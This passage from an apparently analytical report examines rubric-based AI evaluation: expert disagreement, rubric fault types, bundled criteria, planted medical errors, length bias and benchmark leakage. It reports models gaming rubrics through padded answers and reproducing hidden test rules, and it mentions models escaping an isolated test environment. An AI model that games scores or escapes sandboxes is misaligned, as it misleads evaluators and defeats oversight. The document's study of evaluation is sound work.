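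*ClinConsensus* uses a compromise that seems more practical for most subjects. Its physicians write the criteria themselves but consult guidelines and local practice, so someone is still responsible for deciding what the particular patient needs. It would be even better if they recorded which criteria came from a guideline and which were their own opinion.

### What happens when two experts write rubrics for the same task?

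The most direct way to measure an author's influence on a rubric is to have several experts independently write rubrics for the same request, then count how many criteria they share. No published study appears to report this for human experts, though two come close. The 93.9% agreement that Akyürek and colleagues report for PRBench comes from reviews of finished criteria, so it doesn't measure how similar the criteria would be if experts wrote them independently.

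In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and updates the patient's chart. Canvas Medical, which makes the program, ran the study. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases, most of them from real appointments. An automated grader then used both rubrics to rank the same ten notes.

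Shah and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten notes make 45 pairs, so, ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the two rubrics put about 34 pairs in the same order and 11 in the opposite order. The median τ was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the earlier versions of Hyperscribe and between 0.38 and 0.43 for later ones. It fell partly because the notes improved. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, which left smaller differences between notes.

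This is only moderate agreement, and some features of the study should have made it higher. Clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. Every rubric also had to include a criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart. The median rubric had only five criteria, so two of them usually covered the same subjects as the other clinician's. But all ten notes came from the same program, and similar notes are hard to rank consistently.

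Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes before writing a rubric. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the grader scored the clinician's best note above the worst one every time. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed and 1,646 went into the study. These rubrics reflected their writers' preferences well, with a median gap of 83% between the best and worst notes, but agreed much less well with a colleague's rubric. Checking a rubric against its writer's opinion therefore doesn't show that another expert would accept the results.

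The agreement between clinicians in this study is also a fairer standard than perfect agreement for judging rubrics written by models. The model-written rubrics of Tkachenko and colleagues had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the experts' rubrics. The clinicians' agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data, and corresponds to a Spearman correlation of very roughly 0.55 to 0.75. The tasks are different, but this suggests that the models' rubrics differed more from the experts' rubrics than two experts' rubrics differ from each other.

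Shah and colleagues' own comparison is more favourable to models. For later versions of Hyperscribe, rubrics by OpenAI's o3 agreed with the clinicians' rubrics (τ of 0.42 to 0.46) slightly more than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The o3 rubrics weren't necessarily better, because a rubric that contains only the obvious requirements could agree moderately with everyone's and still lack a point only a specialist would think of.

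The other study looks at the criteria themselves. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed five dietitians and five maths teachers. The experts in each field separately wrote criteria for the same three requests. The dietitians' requests were about a breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. Some of their criteria were very specific. One dietitian required the answer to give a daily fluid target in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds, and another ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting.

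Szymanski and colleagues report the average number of criteria on each theme but not how many the experts had in common. The averages still show some differences. Before seeing any answers, the five dietitians wrote an average of 0.2 criteria each about exercise. That is one criterion in total, so four of them didn't mention exercise, even though one request was about losing weight. They wrote an average of 0.4 criteria about consulting a medical professional, or two in total, so at least three dietitians didn't require that either. If one dietitian wrote each rubric in a benchmark, a model's credit for such advice would depend on which dietitian got the task.

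The experts then read three answers to each request and could add or change criteria. The dietitians had no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before this step, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. A rubric therefore depends on the procedure as well as the person, and the same expert would probably write different rubrics under the opposite procedures used in *RubricBench* and by Mehta and colleagues. These experts had never written such criteria and spent only about 25 minutes on each request, so experienced rubric writers with more time might differ less.

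### Evidence from models

Having models write several rubrics for one task is much cheaper than having experts do it. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks. The instructions were identical, and each rubric had about ten criteria. An automated grader then scored the same code with all three.

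When the grader repeated its scoring with the same rubric, the scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between rubrics it was 0.081, about four times as much. Each task had four pieces of code to rank, and any two rubrics produced exactly the same ranking on only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks. This variation came from a single model following one set of instructions, and human experts with different careers would probably vary more. The four-to-one ratio probably wouldn't hold for human graders, though, since physicians are much less consistent than this grader.

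In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), models that each wrote their own rubric gave scores that barely agreed. Giving the models a shared rubric structure raised agreement more than any other change. This suggests that a benchmark's template, such as HealthBench's five axes, may account for some of the agreement between its rubric writers.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Voices, One Reward* that a single author overlooks whole aspects of quality, which they call "dimensional blind spots". In one of their examples, a model wrote rubrics for a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. When the model had no particular role, its rubric gave 3 points for listing all the companies. When it wrote criteria in five roles, including a user, a subject expert and a teacher, the combined rubric gave 3 points for saying that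 covering every company is impractical, so an answer that did well on one rubric would do badly on the other.

The combined rubrics also predicted more accurately which of two answers was better. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on one standard test rose from 64.4% to 74.5%. Since all five roles were the same model, this isn't evidence about human experts, but it suggests an inexpensive way to improve a benchmark, which could ask a second professional to list missing requirements before seeing the first one's rubric.

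Differences between rubric authors affect a benchmark's overall score less than the score on a single task. Gerek and colleagues measured how often code that passed its tests scored higher than code that failed them, counting ties as half. The three sets of rubrics gave 84%, 84% and 82%, although scores on individual tasks changed a lot. If the choice of author shifts each task's score by 0.08, and the shifts are independent, the average over ProfBench's 40 public tasks would shift by only about 0.013. Human authors could easily vary twice as much, but the average would still shift by less than 0.03.

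Adding tasks by more experts corrects the score only if the experts' preferences differ. If most lawyers reward caveats that clients don't want, more tasks by lawyers won't correct the score, and comparing lawyers with each other won't reveal the problem.

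## What faults appear in expert-written rubrics, and do they change scores?

Some faults in a rubric have little to do with its writer's preferences. The baker asked for an answer in under 300 words, but none of the lawyer's four criteria checks the length, so a 3,000-word answer could get full marks. Lawyers who disagreed about the rest of the rubric would probably agree that this is a mistake.

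### Nine kinds of fault

Aich and colleagues sorted such mistakes into a list called RIFT, short for Rubric Failure Taxonomy. Three experts first wrote open-ended criticisms of a set of rubrics, and GPT-5.2 grouped these into possible kinds of fault. The experts then revised the list over several rounds, until further rubrics stopped turning up anything new. They covered 85 rubrics in all, some by people and some by models. These are the nine faults, with simple examples based on RIFT's own definitions:

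| Fault | Request | Faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled ("non-atomic") | Summarise an article | One 10-point criterion for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Subjective | Summarise a study | 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded | Add up 30 invoices | 10 points for correct totals, with no list of the right totals |
| Rigid | Write code to read a data file | Requires one particular software library when others would do |
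| Misaligned | Write a haiku about winter | 5 points for at least five academic citations |
| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points only for tone, grammar and spelling |
| Redundant | Write an essay | 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and being easy to understand |
| Hackable | Give a recommendation | 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, relevant or not |
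| Badly weighted | Write a memo on whether to freeze a project | 5 points for the right filename, 1 for the recommendation |

Two graders are likely to disagree on criteria that are bundled, subjective or ungrounded. The other six faults can do harm even when all graders agree. For example, graders would agree that a haiku fails a criterion requiring academic citations, but that result is not useful for judging the haiku.

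Some faults on the list are defined more narrowly than their names suggest. A criterion can use the word "clear" if it also explains what counts as clear, such as defining the term and giving one example. Two criteria aren't redundant just because one depends on the other, so a rubric can require both that a program runs and that it passes its tests. The list has no category for contradictory criteria, although one HealthBench rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medication.

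The labels are harder to apply to real rubrics than to haikus. The lawyer gave 3 points for suggesting a change to the lease. Under RIFT, a requirement is a fault if the request neither asks for it nor reasonably implies it. The two lawyers disagreed about whether the baker's request implies negotiating advice, so anyone who labels this criterion has to side with one of them.

### Can a model find the faults?

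Aich and colleagues tested this by adding faults to the same 60 GDPval and Terminal-Bench rubrics whose weights they had examined. They damaged half of the criteria in each rubric, using one kind of fault at a time. To simulate missing criteria, a program deleted them. For most of the other faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote criteria, for example by merging two into one or by replacing a real requirement with one that is easy to game, such as a keyword or a minimum length.

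Aich and colleagues introduced each of eight kinds of fault into 60 rubrics, producing 480 damaged versions. They made another 240 by damaging a quarter or three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics, for a total of 720. They tested bad weights separately.

GPT-5.5 then measured 17 properties of each version, such as how relevant its criteria were to the task and how much they repeated each other. From the changes in these properties relative to the original rubric, a simple statistical classifier identified the right fault in 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged versions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It mostly confused similar faults, and its accuracy rose to 89.4% when Aich and colleagues merged subjective with ungrounded, and misaligned with rigid.

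Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each of the same 480 versions and the 60 originals with a fault or "none", and was right 56.7% of the time. It labelled about 180 rubrics misaligned when only 60 were, never identified an ungrounded one, and labelled only 18% of the originals "none".

This comparison favours the classifier, which had the undamaged version of each rubric, while someone checking a real benchmark has only the published one. The originals may also have had faults, since ten of them had weights that conflicted with the simulated panel's view of what was essential. Opus may have been right to object to some of the originals.

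In the experiment, merging criteria made a rubric worse but raised its average relevance score, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A program that picked rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to pick those with merged criteria.

No model answered any of the tasks in this experiment, so it can't show how much the faults change a model's score.

### Faults in HealthBench Professional

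Dixit and Hosseini looked for faults in HealthBench Professional. They used an earlier version of RIFT in which misaligned and rigid are one category. Five models did the labelling, with GPT-5.4 as the main one:

| Fault | Share of | GPT-5.4 alone | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | Criteria | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Ungrounded | Criteria | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Subjective | Criteria | 40.7% | 16.4% |
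| Bundled | Criteria | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Missing criteria | Conversations | 97.7% | 89.1% |

The labels mark more than half of the criteria that physicians wrote as grading the wrong thing or being too strict, but they aren't reliable enough to establish that share. The five models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault. Models agreed much better, at 0.74 to 0.88, when they graded answers against the same rubrics. One model called 1.6% of the rubrics hackable and another 41.9%. A majority vote removes outlying verdicts but not mistakes that most models share, and Opus's results on the planted faults suggest that marking too many criteria as misaligned could be one of those mistakes.

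The definition also fits expert-written rubrics poorly, because experts deliberately add requirements that the user didn't know to ask for, like the roof warning. In an earlier check of HealthBench Professional, published guidelines supported 89% of the clinical criteria, so most of the criteria flagged here must have some medical basis.

The 89.1% figure for missing criteria is easier to believe, because these rubrics have about two criteria each, which can't cover much of what a doctor wants from an answer. MentalHealthBench, a set of mental-health conversations, has about four criteria per conversation, and a single model, GLM-5.3 Flash, found something missing in 64.0% of its rubrics. Longer rubrics may not be the only reason for the lower figure, since the subject and the labelling method also differ.

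Models can also overlook faults. Dixit and Hosseini estimated that between 7% and 19% of 903 criteria from LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from online medical cases, were bundled. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 3.8% of the criteria and Qwen3.8 27B flagged 15.9%. The measured share of faulty criteria in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on which model checks them.

### What happens when someone splits a bundled criterion?

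Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether bundling changes scores. They split each HealthBench Professional criterion containing "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" into several criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same automated grader mark the same answers again.

Suppose that a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three items. Splitting it gives three criteria worth 2 points each:

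| Items in the answer | "At least one of" | "All of" | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An answer with one item gets 6 points under "at least one of" but only 2 after splitting. An answer with two items gets nothing under "all of" but 4 after splitting. Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one of" bundles and raise them for "all of" bundles. This makes the experiment more convincing, because a grader that had just become stricter would lower both.

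Splitting bundled criteria moved scores as predicted. On conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, splitting lowered the average score by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the answers, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. On conversations with an "all of" criterion, splitting raised the average by 18.9 points. The effect on the whole benchmark was smaller because many conversations have no bundled criteria. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the overall score by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised it by 2.7.

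The size of the drop depends on how often an answer contains exactly one of the listed items. This happened in 24% (52 of 219) of the "at least one of" criteria that Dixit and Hosseini could analyse. The share was only about 10% on LiveMedBench, which helps explain why splitting the criteria changed the average there by less than one point.

Dixit and Hosseini compared six models on 512 conversations, using two graders that each scored all six. Splitting every bundle lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under the other, but the models' order stayed the same under both. Under the first grader, the gap between the two best models shrank from 0.9 points to 0.5. When they added a seventh model and compared all seven on 313 conversations, two models that were 0.3 points apart changed places under one of the graders. Bundling seems to matter little for ranking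 models unless they are nearly tied, but it matters more for anyone who reads a score of 54% as a measure of how good the answers are.

Splitting a bundled penalty can raise a score instead of lowering it. If a criterion deducts 6 points for at least one of three errors, an answer with one error loses 6 points before the split and 2 after it. Penalties make up 11% of the "at least one of" criteria in HealthBench Professional and 53% in MentalHealthBench. Under one grader, splitting every bundle in MentalHealthBench raised all four models' scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Under the other, it raised three models' scores and left the fourth almost unchanged. The order of the models again stayed the same.

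Dixit and Hosseini point out that "at least one of" or "all of" may be exactly what the physician intended. If a criterion lists three equally good painkillers and the patient needs only one, an answer that names all three isn't three times as good as an answer that names one. If the criterion lists a drug, its dose and how often to take it, an answer without the dose may be useless, and two thirds of the points would be too generous. The experiment can't show whether the score before or after splitting is better, so clinicians would have to judge that.

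Even so, Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark writers to score bundled requirements separately. That goes further than their evidence supports. It would be safer to state whether the bundled items are alternatives, only one of which is needed, or parts of a whole, and to split only the parts that are useful on their own.

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, argue that a weighted checklist is the wrong format for such rules. For example, a rubric for a patient with a penicillin allergy should reward other antibiotics and penalise amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, unless the answer adds a warning. They had models turn rubrics into short programs that can contain conditions like this. The programs are fast and return the same result every time. On HealthBench questions, however, the best one ranked a physician's answer above a deliberately mismatched one only 53% of the time,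 when guessing would give 50%. Ordinary written criteria did no better, at 52%. Both tests used general criteria for the whole benchmark, which are much less informative than criteria written for one conversation.

Dixit and Hosseini tested only one of these faults, bundling, in this way, so the high rates of rigid or subjective criteria might change scores a great deal or hardly at all.

### Do rubrics catch dangerous errors?

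A rubric can be free of all nine faults and still miss an error that its writer didn't foresee. Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens with hallucinations (convincing but false statements) by planting errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Their earlier test had used ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. For each answer, two other models decided which of 13 kinds of error could apply, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication (a reason the patient must not take a drug) or an invented study. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted a single error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care. The benchmark's usual grader then scored both the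 original and the edited answer with the benchmark's own rubric.

Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 pairs from HealthBench, each made up of an original answer and an altered version. Two reviewers looked at each pair. In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection, and the altered version suggested aspirin. Both reviewers objected, and one explained that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in children. In 80.3% of all reviews, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, and most disagreements were about subtler changes, such as added confidence or an invented citation.

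In most cases, the error made no difference to the score:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Some of the cases where the original scored higher must be luck, because graders aren't perfectly consistent. If luck favours each version equally often, the third and last columns contain about the same number of lucky results, and subtracting one from the other leaves the share of errors that the rubric caught. That share is roughly 20% on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional, where a model could put a dangerous error in every answer and lose very little.

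The results on HealthBench depended a lot on the kind of error. The original scored higher in 73% of pairs where the error was telling a patient to wait when they needed urgent care, and in 60% where it was recommending the wrong treatment. For wrong doses, the original scored higher in only 20% of pairs, and the altered version scored higher in 12%. For wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, the figures were 16% and 12%. Yet in every case the reviewers saw, they had said the wrong dose or threshold could change the patient's care.

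This pattern makes sense given how people write rubrics. A physician who reads a message about chest pain knows that the answer must recommend urgent care, so the rubric covers it. But the physician can't know which drugs a model will mention or which doses it will get wrong. HealthBench Professional probably does worst because its rubrics are so short.

The ties don't seem to depend on which model graded the answers or inserted the errors. Ties remained the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM-5.2 graded the HealthBench answers, and results were almost the same when two other models replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in inserting errors. The model that wrote the answers mattered more. When the same model inserted the errors, 60% of pairs tied for o3's answers, compared with 39% for answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model. Rubrics may therefore become less sensitive to errors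 as answers improve, although a comparison of a few models can't establish that.

These errors were artificial, and a model's natural mistakes might be easier or harder to catch. Farrow and colleagues also didn't verify that the original answers were correct, but the comparison would still be fair if an original had errors, because the altered version has the same errors plus one more.

One remedy is to add a criterion for each kind of error, though the rubric's writer has to know which kinds to expect. On a sample of HealthBench answers, the added criteria let the grader detect 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the grader also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

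Farrow and colleagues had some success with a program that breaks an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. They tried it on 380 tied HealthBench pairs. It picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were false, so they could be real errors or false alarms. The program would be more useful for showing a physician where to look than for changing a score automatically.

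### Why longer answers score higher

Most criteria give points for something the answer contains, so a longer answer can earn more points out of the same total. The baker asked for under 300 words. Suppose one model writes 250 words on the roof and the five-year term and scores 12/15, or 0.80. Another writes 3,000 words about every clause in the lease, including a change to ask for, and scores 1.00. The baker would probably prefer the first answer.

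The longer answer is also more likely to contain a mistake. But the lawyer's rubric deducts points only for saying that the lease is safe to sign, so getting the rent or the notice period wrong loses none. Farrow and colleagues' results suggest that real rubrics often work this way. An extra statement can earn points if it happens to meet a criterion, and it usually loses none if it's false. Replacing the automated grader with a perfect one wouldn't help much, because the longer answer does meet more criteria.

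Some benchmark scores now include a deduction for length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores with and without it. With the deduction, Opus 5's score fell from 73.4% to 59.8% on HealthBench Professional and from 67.1% to 57.8% on HealthBench. The 13.6-point deduction on HealthBench Professional is slightly larger than Opus 5's 13.1-point improvement over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 60.3% before the deduction.

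Length can therefore greatly affect how two models compare. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an unadjusted HealthBench Professional score of 62.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which is 11 points below Opus 5's. Terra's answers averaged 3,618 characters. After adjustment for length, Terra ranks second of three listed models, between scores of 60.5 and 55.7, so it is at most about 4 points behind Opus 5 and could be slightly ahead. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

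The 13.6 points are the size of a penalty that someone chose, so they also don't measure how much Opus 5 gained from writing at length. To measure that gain, researchers could shorten the same answers, keep the advice that matters most to the user, and grade them again, much as Dixit and Hosseini did with bundled criteria.

A general deduction also applies equally to padding and to detail that a patient needs. When the request sets a limit, as the baker's did, a criterion that checks the limit would be fairer.

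## How can a rubric leak, and what does leakage do to the score?

Even a rubric without faults gives a misleading score if the model has already been exposed to its contents. A model that has seen the lawyer's four criteria can warn the baker about the roof without opening the lease, and get the same 7 points as a model that read all thirty pages and found the clause.

Rubric leakage is any way for a model to get the content of a rubric other than by working out what the task needs. In the bakery example, it could happen in four ways:

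- The baker's request asks "who pays for the roof?", which gives away the 7-point criterion.
- The lawyer publishes the request and the rubric, and a developer collects the page along with the rest of the web as training data.
- A developer uses the lawyer's rubric, or hundreds of similar rubrics about leases, to reward good answers during training.
- The model has web access during the test, searches for the wording of the request, and finds the rubric.

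### Requests that give away the criteria

*PaperGym* (2026) measured how often a question gives away a criterion in its rubric. Wang, Lu and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The model picked out 11.9% of the criteria in HealthBench and between 17% and 34% in four sets of research questions. The team worries that a model could earn points on such criteria by paraphrasing the question.

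Whether a leak matters depends on what the criterion requires. If the baker asks for under 300 words and a criterion checks the length, the request reveals the criterion, but the model still has to write a short answer. But if a criterion gives points for stating that the lease runs for five years, the model can earn them by repeating the baker's words.

Some overlap between the request and the rubric is also necessary, because a fair request states its requirements and a good rubric checks them. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, requires at least one criterion for every explicit requirement in the request. Tkachenko and colleagues' method for generating rubrics includes a step that adds a criterion for any stated requirement that lacks one. A rubric with no overlap would miss the stated requirements, as the lawyer's rubric misses the word limit.

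The 11.9% figure is also hard to interpret because "infer" can mean several things. Recognising that chest pain needs urgent care is an inference too, and it is the skill that HealthBench is supposed to test.

Wang, Lu and colleagues reduced the overlap to 3.7% in their own dataset by taking each question from a scientific paper's goal and background, and most of the criteria from its method and experiments. This makes paraphrasing useless, but a criterion may then require the method that the original researchers happened to choose. GPT-5.1 scored 37% on their test of new methods and 62% on an older set where the model could infer 31% of the criteria. The lower score may mean that the new test is harder to game, or that it penalises good plans that differ from the original researchers' method.

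### What is public?

OpenAI published all of HealthBench, including the conversations, rubrics and grading code. GDPval is less open. A set of slides by Patwardhan and colleagues lists the requests and reference files for its 220 public tasks but doesn't mention rubrics. The rubrics for most of these tasks must be available too, though, because *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports an "official rubric score" for 201 of them, leaving out the other 19 because they involve media such as audio.

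People outside Scale AI can also get PRBench's requests and rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI used them to check their own generated rubrics. A developer could therefore train on material from all three benchmarks, on purpose or by accident.

### Rubrics in the training data

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they have to look for signs of it in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model was given a few solved problems and one new problem, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other problems from the same test, in order and with their solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble". In total, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, word for word.

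The same paper has an example that is closer to a leaked rubric than HumanEval, which has no rubrics. Terminal-Bench checks a model's work with tests the model can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included the exact ranges of the four voices, which the hidden test checks but the task doesn't mention. During normal work, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while the older Kimi K3 did so on 1.

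Textbooks also give ranges for choral voices, so the Bach example isn't conclusive. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in an earlier audit, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly repeats. They edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept following that rule. The same method would work on the baker's task. If someone edited the lease to make the landlord pay for the roof, a model that still warned the baker about roof repairs would probably have seen the rubric.

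Memorising test items can raise a model's score a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a small model on ordinary examples and another on ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six reasoning tests. The second copy scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for the first.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can use a rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with rubrics modelled on HealthBench's. They tested the trained model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench conversations. They excluded these from training and used only the other 4,000 as a source of examples.

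The training conversations came from other collections of medical dialogues. For each one, a program searched the 4,000 HealthBench conversations for similar cases and criteria. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a new rubric. As examples, it had the full rubrics of the three closest cases and 15 other criteria, which it was told not to copy. The model in training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote eight answers to each conversation. Another model checked each answer against the new rubric, and the reward was the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer met.

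These are the scores on HealthBench-Hard, overall and on four of its five axes:

| Model | Overall | Completeness | Accuracy | Communication quality | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 7.0 | 0.8 | 24.1 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| After 2,000 conversations | 27.5 | 38.1 | 31.8 | 45.3 | 43.7 |
| After 28,000 conversations | 37.3 | 48.9 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
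| GPT-4.1, for comparison | 13.2 | 0 | 30.5 | 70.6 | 60.5 |

A very small model ended up with almost three times GPT-4.1's score. Most of the gain was in completeness, while communication got worse and instruction following barely changed. The answers also became much longer, with the average in one run rising from about 560 tokens (words or parts of words) early in training to 2,288 at the end. The model seems to have learned, at least in part, to write the long, thorough answers that HealthBench's rubrics reward.

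Some of what it learned is clearly useful. In one test conversation, a user describes severe mood swings a month after giving birth. The original model offered reassurance. The trained model also told the user to contact emergency services if they had thoughts of harming themselves or others, see a doctor, and track the symptoms. This advice earned 26 points and avoided a 10-point penalty. A doctor would probably approve, but a model that had learned to add the same advice to every answer about mood would also earn these points, without tailoring it to the user.

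Wang, Liu and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing the text of the 4,000 conversations with that of the 1,000 test conversations. Very few pairs had both a nearly identical request and a very similar rubric, but many of the rubrics were similar, which they attribute to shared templates. They conclude that the result shows "generalization to unseen prompts within a common rubric framework", not that the model would do well under a completely new kind of rubric.

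That is a fair conclusion, and another of their experiments supports it. When a model wrote the training rubrics without any HealthBench examples, the trained model scored 10.7 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 17.9 when the rubric writer had the examples and 7.2 before training. (A different grader produced these scores, so they don't match the table.) About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on the HealthBench examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to rubric quality, because the rubrics written with examples were more specific to each case. Quality probably explains some of the difference, but the examples also show what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward. Grading the trained model with rubrics from an unrelated group of physicians would help separate the two explanations.

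Other researchers have trained on a benchmark's own tasks. *ARCANE* (2025) uses 175 of GDPval's 220 public tasks for training and 44 for evaluation. This is a normal way to test a training method, but the resulting model's score on all 220 tasks would not be comparable with other models' scores.

Developers can also buy imitations of GDPval tasks. Snorkel AI's *GDPVal+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks* offers thousands of tasks from more than 100 occupations to "train and evaluate agents". Each comes with reference files, a model solution and a weighted rubric. Appen's *GDPVal Tasks* lists 600 "GDPval-style" tasks, with more than 1,000 expected by the end of the month. The licence is non-exclusive, so several developers can buy the same tasks.

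Snorkel AI describes its tasks as original, so buying them doesn't give a developer the answers to GDPval. Training on thousands of realistic work tasks may well make a model better at real work, which is what GDPval is meant to measure. It may also teach the model the format and habits that GDPval's graders like. A developer could distinguish these effects by checking whether the gain on GDPval also appears on a test of professional work with a different format and different graders.

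This kind of leakage can happen even if nobody trains on a rubric. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that developers keep the methods that raise their models' scores on a popular benchmark. Over time, this fits the models to the benchmark much as training on it would.

### Looking up the rubric during the test

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats answers that a model finds during a test as a separate type of contamination. Its examples come from other kinds of test, such as some coding tests where the project's version history contained the correct fix and the model could simply look it up.

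Rubric benchmarks can have the same problem. In GDPval-AA, where models can browse the web, a model that found a task's rubric would learn what the task writer considered important, even though the judges don't use the rubric. The study that put HealthBench questions to Google's AI search summaries could also have been affected, because the summaries draw on web pages and HealthBench is on the web.

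This type of leakage depends on how the test is run. Giving the model web access could make an otherwise fair test unfair, so a benchmark's builder can't rule out leakage for every user. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the model and reading the record of what it did. But isolation would make some GDPval tasks impossible, such as those that involve finding music online. It can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a cyber-security test with relaxed safety settings broke out of their isolated environment.

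### Does leakage change which model comes first?

Leakage can raise every score without changing the order of the models. If A and B are two models, and inflation is the number of points that each gains from leakage, then:

A's measured lead = A's true lead + (A's inflation − B's inflation)

Suppose that without leakage, model A would score 60% and model B would score 55%. If leakage adds 10 points to both scores, A still leads by 5, but if it adds 10 points only to B's score, B leads by 5.

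*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests which of these is more common by comparing 47 public models' results on original and paraphrased questions from four standard benchmarks. A model should do better on the original wording only if it has memorised the question. The models ranked almost identically on the two versions (correlation 0.997), and none moved more than three places. A model gained clearly more than the others from the original wording in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark, and the result held on a second set of newly written questions.

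The method can detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one of these fell 17 places on a maths benchmark when the questions were paraphrased.

However, the 47 models are old ones such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and newer models may differ. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated the scores of its four base models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This adjustment is too harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked items anyway. ERNIE would still be first if all four models could have solved about two thirds of them, but last if they could have solved only half. So the effect on the ranking is uncertain, but these models clearly didn't benefit equally from the leaks.

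There are also reasons to expect larger changes in ranking on rubric benchmarks. All the benchmarks in the ranking study have short answers, and its main check tests whether a model has memorised a question's exact wording. A model trained on imitation rubrics hasn't memorised any questions, so it would do equally well on original and paraphrased requests, and the check would not detect the leak.

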